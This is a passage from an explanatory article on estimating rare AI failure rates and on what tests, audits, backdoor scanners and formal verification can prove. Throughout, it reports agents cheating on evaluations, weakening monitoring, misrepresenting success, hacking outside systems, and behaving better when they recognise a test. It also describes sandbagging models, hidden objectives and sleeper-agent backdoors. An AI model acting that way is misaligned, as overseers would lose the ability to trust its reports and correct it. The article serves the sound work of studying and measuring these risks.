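| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Making 10,000 attempts at every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful answer in four steps.

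1. Record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and take the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the activity makes harmful answers more likely.
2. Bring the altered model closer to the original, by blending the two models' word probabilities and by using the altered version only for the first part of each answer.
3. Use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that should give the steadiest estimates.
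4. Sample answers from the altered model, let a judge mark them as harmful or not, and weight them by the formula above.

The estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. The researchers checked their estimates on the harmful requests against 10,000 plain samples. When the probability is one in 10,000, that many samples contain only one harmful answer on average, so the check is rough for the lowest probabilities. The method needs white-box access, and its estimate will probably be too low if the altered model hardly ever produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give.

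Each of these probabilities also applies to only one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. To predict harm on requests they had not tested, they used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods larger than any on record. Their predictions of average and worst-case harm were accurate, but the method assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones.

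### Deciding which estimate is better

An estimate of a tiny probability can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still differ from the true value by very little. Wu and Hilton therefore gave each estimate a penalty of *r* − ln *r* − 1, where *r* is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero, which importance sampling returns whenever it finds no failure, gets an infinite penalty.

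Wu and Hilton avoided the infinities by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody knows the true probabilities in practice. Their scoring rule gives a zero estimate a large but finite penalty and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

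They also tested a new estimation method on the same kind of small model. It reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. To estimate a probability of one in a million, for instance, it could select the tenth of internal states closest to causing the failure, generate variations on those, select the closest tenth again, and continue for six rounds. The probability at each round is easy to measure, and multiplying these probabilities gives the estimate. Its weakness is that the variations come from a fitted approximation to the model's internal states instead of from real inputs.

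The new method often did better than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate, and an insurer might reasonably prefer it for that reason. But all these results concern tiny models and single tokens, and nobody has shown that the methods can estimate how often a large model gives dangerous medical advice.

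### When real inputs differ from test inputs

This arithmetic assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests, but 1% of its real conversations are of a kind the tests left out, and it fails in a tenth of those. At a million conversations a day, that is 1,000 failures, over three times the upper bound from the rule of three.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives a real example of how much the source of the inputs can matter. Transluce, a research organisation, used language models to look for severe misbehaviour in 8,600 sessions in which AI agents wrote software for real users. Some sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff.

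| Severe misbehaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening monitoring or review without permission | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Misrepresenting success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

If the 0.0% means no cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.08%. That bound would have been too low for the SWE-chat users by a factor of more than 20. The two sources may have differed in models, tasks and users' habits, and Zhang warns against using this data to compare models.

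Test designers often don't try to match the mix of prompts a model receives in use. According to OpenAI, companies generally test models before release on a mix of synthetic, handwritten and real prompts chosen to be difficult. Such prompts are good for finding failures, but a 2% failure rate on them does not imply a 2% failure rate in use. Even if a model passes every test, the result puts no numerical bound on its failure rate in situations that nobody thought to include.

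Attackers deliberately change the distribution of inputs a model receives. A message that would appear by chance once in a trillion conversations becomes common once someone discovers that it works and posts it online.

### Tests the model has already seen, and models that change

A model's training data may include the test questions, or even the answers. Developers train language models on enormous collections of web pages, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy of a test in this data can inflate a model's score. Results on memorised questions are poor evidence of how the model will perform on new ones.

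Agents that can search the web may also find a test's answers while taking it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this problem with BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure information online. Answers had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

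Barez and colleagues note that a test describes the model as it was at the time, and that the evidence becomes less reliable as the weights change. A company that updates its model every month and wants to bound its failure rate at one in a million needs three million new failure-free tests each month. It could reuse the old results if it knew the update had not affected the relevant behaviour, but it would need separate evidence for that.

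### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass every test it recognises. Suppose a model recognises 4,000 of its 10,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 6,000 are then evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and they give a bound of 5 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. A model is probably most likely to recognise the dramatic, dangerous scenarios, for which testers most need evidence.

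*Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance*, a forum post, points out that people who call a model "eval-aware" usually mean several things at once: it can tell when a task is a test, its behaviour depends on the context, and it uses information about the test to choose its behaviour. Most published figures measure only whether the model notices that it is being tested.

They suggest that models notice more often than they used to, though different testers measure awareness differently.

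- Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported awareness in 1–2% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for later experimental models.
- Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.
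- Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found stated awareness in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.
- Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 is 43%, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

The drop to 16% is not necessarily reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) looked for this unstated awareness in the internal activity of several open models, most of which almost never mentioned being tested. It found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked, and that awareness disappeared when the researchers removed instructions prompting the model to reflect on its own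 thinking.

Anthropic's figure is also based on internal activity. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge counts the cases where awareness seems to have shaped a real choice. Saying that awareness shaped a choice is a causal claim, and Karvonen and colleagues found that three such tools did not help predict causes, which is a reason for some caution about the 43%. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

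### Whether awareness makes models look safer

Models may behave better when they know someone is testing them. Hobbhahn reported that suppressing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that this awareness has already influenced alignment test results.

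*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, run in November 2026, that gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

Fable 5.2 had also cheated in only about 10% of runs on a larger set of such tasks, a third of the next best model's rate. Yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grading system, which suggests that its low rate came partly from recognising traps. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and withdrew an earlier title that described the model as "very, very paranoid".

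*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) provides the best evidence against a simple version of this worry. It compares how agents from six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. If that is generally true, tests overestimate how often models fail in real use, and a developer who relies on those failure rates is being cautious.

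Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test or an incorrect one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated an incorrect purpose. For instance, an agent might ignore a warning because it assumes the test is about finishing the job.

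*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its boundaries. This could also explain why a single line stating that the benchmark measured behaviour had such a large effect on Fable 5.2.

So a model's awareness that it is being tested can bias a test in either direction, and the share of tests it recognises does not determine the size of the bias. The comparison with real use is more informative, but Hsu and Arnesen's result depends on how closely the test situations match the real ones, which may have been easier.

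### Testing closer to real use

Building tests from real conversations can make them more representative. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, uses conversations with a recent model, with personal details removed. The researchers keep the beginning of each conversation and have the new model continue it. This gives the new model realistic inputs in realistic proportions, and fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI has extended the method to agents that use tools. But the conversations come from users of the previous model, and people may ask a more capable model to do different things.

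Developers can also measure failures after release, as Zhang did. A service with a million conversations a day could collect three million in three days, and a model's awareness of tests matters much less because these conversations aren't tests. But any failures affect real people, so it makes sense to release a model to a few users first. A small release limits the damage but also reduces the number of conversations, and the first users may not be typical.

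Failures in use can be measured only if they are noticed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has been tracking how easily monitors can catch an agent that does something undesirable. Its report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If monitors miss more failures, the measured failure rate will fall even when the true rate does not.

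### The agents that left their test environments

Several agents caused harm during tests in 2026. Zhang reports that an internal OpenAI agent hacked the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports another incident, in which agents took sustained action against real people during a test of hacking ability, going beyond their task. This happened in a small number of runs.

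Earlier tests had shown models looking for ways to score well without doing the task as intended, as the agent that hacked Hugging Face did. In November 2025 Hobbhahn described models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" while they were being tested, and in March 2026 Anthropic published the case of the decrypted answers. But neither result gave a probability that an agent would break into another organisation's systems to get a better score.

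A third result came too late to count as a public warning. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in an AISI study cheated on hacking tasks and that most did not admit it when asked. The article appeared on 22 July, the same week as news of the OpenAI incident.

Cheating is also easy to miss in a test score. A grader that checks only for the right answer will record a stolen answer as a success. The rule of three would then give a low upper bound on the failure rate, even though the agent had done something far worse than answer incorrectly. The bound covers only failures that somebody has defined and checked for.

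The incidents also show that looking for rare failures can be dangerous. If an agent does serious damage once in 10,000 runs, a tester who runs it 30,000 times should expect serious damage about three times. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of them around the end of September, after restricting the agents' internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering the design of the tests.

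These precautions make the tests safer but less realistic. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. An agent in a more restricted environment has fewer ways to cause harm and perhaps more reason to suspect a test. If it completes 10,000 runs without an incident, the bound of 3 in 10,000 applies only under those restrictions, so a company that gives the same agent open internet access cannot rely on that bound.

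## Can an audit rule out a hidden weakness or objective?

Random tests measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. In an audit, people search deliberately for something hidden, such as a message that gets past the assistant's safeguards, a backdoor (behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present) or an objective that the model pursues without disclosing it. A single reproducible example proves that the weakness or objective exists. If the auditors find nothing, they may have missed it, so the value of that result depends on how often they miss something that is there.

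### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that the assistant has a hidden objective. Let *d* be the audit's detection rate, which is the probability that the auditors find such an objective if it exists, and suppose they never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability that the assistant has a hidden objective is

0.1(1 − *d*) / [0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9].

| Detection rate | Probability of a hidden objective after a clean audit |
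|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 22% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Lowering the probability to one in 10,000 would take a detection rate of 99.91%. People will disagree about the initial 10%, but whatever probability they start with, a clean audit multiplies the odds by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the detection rate. If the auditors also wrongly flag a share *f* of models that have nothing hidden, the multiplier is (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), so a clean result lowers the odds by less.

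The detection rate also depends on what the model is hiding. Suppose the 10% consists of a 5% chance of a blatant objective, which the audit finds 90% of the time, and a 5% chance of a well-concealed one, which it never finds. A clean audit cuts the chance of a blatant objective to about 0.5%, but the chance of a concealed one rises slightly, to 5.2%, because the audit has made a blatant one less likely. Repeating the same audit would not help find the concealed objective.

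### Planting a behaviour and looking for it

Researchers can't measure *d* on ordinary models, because nobody has a full list of their hidden behaviours. Instead, they train a model to have a particular hidden behaviour and test whether auditors who don't know about it can find it. Models trained this way are called "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind auditing game of this kind. Researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed a reward model, an AI that grades a chatbot's answers during training, would rate highly. Claude had been taught a list of 52 invented errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. It exploited even errors it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had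 a general objective rather than a list of habits. It had also learned not to admit to this objective.

Four teams then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the odd behaviour to errors in reward models and list those errors. The three teams with access to a sample of the training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. One researcher on the fastest team needed only 90 minutes. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder to find suspicious concepts in the model's internal activity and the training documents associated with them.

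However, an ordinary search of the training data for the same phrase found such documents equally well. The autoencoder was more useful for explaining a particular answer. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, searching the data for similar text found only recipes, but the autoencoder showed features about reward-model errors. Switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and a real model's fault may not be explained by a small set of documents.

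People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the game to an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. The agent won 13% of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the original game while developing this agent, so its success rate may be too high. Another agent held hundreds of probing conversations with test models and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review many suspicious transcripts. Testing for a suspected behaviour is much easier than working out which behaviour to suspect. A third agent wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had already named, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.

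Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two innocent ones. A researcher, given two hours and about 2,100 transcripts per model from an automated auditor, correctly classified all five. The automated auditor's overall report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had flagged nearly all the incriminating conversations when it reviewed them individually, but they got lost among thousands of others when it summarised the results.

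Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, because an audit with that rate would succeed three times in a row 5% of the time. At 37%, a clean audit would lower our 10% only to 6.5%. The saboteurs also made no attempt to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues note that a model might behave well throughout if it recognised the audit.

Concealment can make an audit much less reliable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. Another team queried the models, examined their internals and trained them further, but could not reliably identify the ones that underperformed on purpose.

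### AuditBench

A game with only one or five models gives a very rough estimate of the detection rate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and inventing citations about AI safety. Each behaviour appears in four models, which combine two ways of planting it (example conversations, or documents describing the behaviour) with two ways of training the model not to confess. Before the training against confession, the models taught from documents confessed in about 51% of tests and those taught from conversations in about 9%. The stronger kind of training cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

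An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made up to ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion (the model continues plain text), with automated prompts | 58.0% |
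| User sampling (the model writes the user's side of the conversation), with automated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the agent writes the start of the model's answer), with automated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without automated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (altering internal activity to make the model more honest) | 22.3% |

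The three best tools need only black-box access, but they were no better than chatting when the agent had to write its own prompts. The improvement came from a second AI model, which wrote many different prompts and returned all the results. With user sampling, for example, the model that flatters Anthropic researchers wrote messages as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies and found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model.

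White-box tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools raised the agent's average success on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. These results may not generalize to other ways of using a model's internals, because three of the five white-box tools read the model's activity on 50 generic prompts, where a behaviour that needs a special context may leave little trace.

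Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools could produce accurate evidence without helping the agent. They give three reasons.

- The agent used good tools too little. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-completion tool, it never used it.
- Some tools distracted it. With Petri's transcripts, it identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have.
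- It often failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A better agent might close some of this gap. But these rates come from a test that favoured the agent, because every model had a planted behaviour, the agent knew this, and it had ten guesses. The results also do not measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none.

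The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. If we took these as detection rates for the assistant, a clean audit would reduce our 10% estimate to 5.1% or 8.0%. To choose between these figures, we would need to know which group the assistant would resemble if it had a hidden objective.

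### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how easily it can be found. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then applied four white-box methods. The ease of finding the quirk still varied greatly with the method of planting. It was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into a model's normal training than when they added it afterwards, and mixing it in is probably closer to how natural faults arise.

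Planting a behaviour can also damage a model's other abilities. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined an older set of models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. One of these models answered only "yes" or "no", even when asked for its reasons. An auditor's failure with such a model is weak evidence about audits of a model that can hold a conversation.

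Wang and colleagues then planted three biases in versions of Llama-3.1-8B that answer medical questions. The models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients and low doses for Asian patients. Versions trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers kept more of the original model's medical accuracy than versions trained to imitate examples. An AI auditor investigated 163 versions that showed their bias reliably. It did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias, and it did much better when a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias.

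The visibility of a model's bias also correlated with how well the model had kept its other abilities, but the direction varied. Among models with the race bias, a white-box tool revealed more of the bias in those with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, the bias was less visible in those with better conversation skills (−0.40). These correlations don't show that damage to the other abilities made the biases easier or harder to find, but they make it hard to correct a detection rate for unrealistic planting. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones, which would make their success rates too high. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such rates could be either too high or too low.

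Auditing methods can also be tested on faults that nobody planted, as Kane, Jiao and colleagues did in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026). Their method briefly trains the model on examples of a suspected behaviour while changing only a small share of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it faster. They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. Training 5% of the adjustable weights brought this behaviour to 64% of the level that full training produced. The figure was 0% for two comparison behaviours, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs.

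This is encouraging because the auditor does not need to know when the behaviour appears, though somebody still has to think of the behaviour. However, the comparison treats lashing out and recommending drugs as absent. Kane and colleagues assumed this because an earlier large search had found no prompts that produced them, but the detection rate of that search is also unknown. They also have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

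### Telling an objective from a habit

A deceptive objective is even harder to test for than a hidden behaviour. To measure a deception detector's error rates, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough such examples. The most dangerous deception is strategic, where the model tries to create a false belief to get some result. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be deceiving its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model that has learned to give wrong answers whenever it sees a trigger may be following a reflex, and a detector that recognises this behaviour may still miss strategic deception.

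Prompting a model to deceive somebody may not produce real deception, because the model may treat the prompt as a request for fiction. A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie. Training a model to hold a false belief has the same problem, because researchers still need to check what it believes, and they cannot rely on its answers if it has also learned to hide the belief.

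In the clearest examples, the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. But a detector that works on these might only be recognising the statement, and it could miss a model that plans without writing the plan down. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors work on strategic deception, though they do not claim that detectors will fail. Without such a test, nobody knows how much it should reassure us when a detector finds nothing.

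### Sleeper agents and backdoor scanners

Backdoors are easier to test for, because the researcher who plants one knows the trigger and can check whether it works. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave helpfully until a cue appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt, and then to do something harmful. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes how these "sleeper agents" pass standard safety tests. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The experiment did not show that models develop backdoors by themselves.

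Defences have improved since then. Microsoft's scanner searches for likely triggers without needing information about what the backdoor does. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. A detection rate of 88% would reduce our 10% to 1.3%, while the best overall rate in AuditBench, 58%, would reduce it only to 4.5%. But Microsoft says that the scanner needs the model's files, works less well on backdoors whose output varies, and may miss some types altogether. More specialised training that doesn't require knowing the trigger has also removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training did.

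Some methods can show an auditor where to search for a backdoor without showing that the model has one. On a copy of a sleeper agent, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked highest the prompts that were similar to the trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-scoring model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering the application very slightly. The paper proves two results about what the bank can detect.

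- With black-box access, the bank cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, unless it does an infeasible amount of computing. This holds for any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist.
- With full access to the weights and training data, the bank still cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. This holds only for certain simple learning methods, including one for networks with a single hidden layer, and assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

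Nobody has proved these assumptions, but much of modern cryptography relies on similar ones. If they hold, the detection rate for such a backdoor is practically zero, so a clean audit does not change the odds that one is present. The full-access result does not cover the large networks behind language models. Both results also assume a dishonest developer, so they do not show that an objective that arose by accident would be as hard to detect.

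Later work has found ways around the limit in some cases. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed how to remove some backdoors without detecting them. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting is wrong on a few unknown inputs, and we want 3 + 5. We pick a random number, such as 41, ask for 3 + 41 and 5 − 41, and then ask for the sum of the two answers. If we repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common result, a few wrong answers will not matter. The same idea works for trained models if the true relationship between inputs and answers is simple enough, for instance nearly linear. That might be true of some loan data, but it is unlikely to be true of everything people ask an assistant.

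*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studied backdoors that must work for a randomly chosen trigger. It found that defence with limited computing power is impossible if the set of possible models is rich enough to support obfuscation, which means disguising a program so that nobody can work out how it operates.

Whether a defender can find a backdoor also depends on how the attacker can influence training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered an attacker who can do so only through the training labels. Training can install a trigger rule only if it can learn the rule from those labels, and a defender with full access and equally many labelled examples can then learn it in the same way. However, the proof is about reconstructing the trigger rule, and a defender who does not yet suspect a backdoor will have no labelled examples to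 learn from.

Kaneko's result does not help the bank in the 2022 example, because the company controls the whole training process. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that such a company could prove to its client that it had run an agreed training procedure correctly, including the choice of random numbers. The proof would take considerably more computing than the training. It also works only if the bank can specify the procedure, and the bank is often paying the company for that expertise.

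## What can be proved about a whole network?

Formal verification tries to prove directly how a finished model behaves. Proof that a company followed an agreed training procedure would not show this. A verifier is a program that takes a network with fixed weights, a set *S* of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in *S*. If it succeeds, the worst-case claim is true, however good or bad anyone is at finding failures.

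### A proof by splitting into cases

ReLU, a very common kind of unit, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The following network has two of these units:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and we want to prove that *y* is never negative. Trying a million inputs would turn up no counterexample, but that would not prove it. The simplest way to prove it is to track the range of possible values through the network.

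1. *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies in [0, 2], so the first ReLU outputs something in [0, 2].
2. *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies in [−1, 1], so the second ReLU outputs something in [0, 1].
3. *y* therefore lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0], which is [−1, 2].

These interval bounds are correct, but they allow negative values. For *y* to be −1, the first unit would have to output 0 and the second 1, which would require *x*₁ to be both 0 and 1. Interval bounds treat the two units as independent, so they include combinations of outputs that cannot occur.

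A tighter method bounds each unit with straight lines and keeps track of how each bound depends on the inputs. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2, so *y* is at least (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2. This simplifies to (*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 1)/2, which is never below −0.5, but that bound is still too low for the proof.

Splitting on the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂ completes the proof.

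- If *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂, the second ReLU outputs 0, so *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is not negative.
- If *x*₁ > *x*₂, both units pass their inputs on unchanged, so *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which is not negative either.

This is a small example of branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds, splits any case that they do not settle, and repeats until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. The difficulty is that if *k* units could each be on or off, there may be 2ᵏ cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that proving robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a verifier that always reaches an answer may need exponential time in the worst case. Practical verifiers depend on bounds tight enough to make most splits unnecessary.

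### Around one input or over all of them

Most of this research concerns local robustness, which means that every input close to a given one gets the same label. For a photograph, "close" might mean that no pixel changes by more than 2 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. One proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look like the original, and each new photograph needs its own proof.

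Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has also proved local robustness. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give figures in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* for several image classifiers trained to make such proofs easier. One of them labels 83.5% of small photographs correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2 levels. A version trained for changes of up to 8 levels labels 57.2% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Certified accuracy is an average over worst-case proofs for individual images, so it suggests how often a proof would succeed for a new photograph from the same source, but it does not prove robustness for any photograph that a verifier has not checked.

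The bank needs the loan-scoring model to approve everyone who earns £20,000 or more, at any age and with any level of debt, which is a property of the whole input space. Because the model has only three inputs, a verifier could probably prove or disprove this. Given the model that refuses everyone aged 61, the verifier would return a 61-year-old as a counterexample, even if the flaw affected very few applicants. A proof of local robustness around the 34-year-old would miss the flaw, because nobody aged 61 is close to her.

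Proofs over a whole input space are feasible mainly for small networks with few inputs. The task in cersyve, one of the competition's benchmarks, is to determine whether a network that certifies a control system as safe meets the required conditions in every state within fixed limits. The benchmark's networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

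The competition's main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. They came from 24 benchmarks, including these five.

| Benchmark | Subject | Parameters | Inputs | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | Safety of control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 |
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
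| TinyImageNet | Classifying photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 instances (94%), 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

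Researchers choose benchmarks that today's tools have some chance of solving, so the 94% does not measure the share of useful questions about networks that verifiers can answer. A deliberately minimal tool solved 46% of the instances, so some of the benchmarks are easy. The largest network is also small compared with language models. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small one, has nearly 60 times as many parameters.

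Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks, because standard verifiers have to fit the weights and the bounds on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the work over two. Splitting both the weights and the calculation halved peak memory, but the method fell back on interval bounds for some units. On a six-layer network, the resulting bounds were off by as much as 792. Splitting only the storage of the weights gave exactly the same bounds as without splitting and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. Such savings allow verification of somewhat larger networks, but they don't reduce the exponential number of cases.

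### Proofs about the program that actually runs

Verifiers usually analyze an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 has no exact 32-bit form and rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 even in 32 bits.

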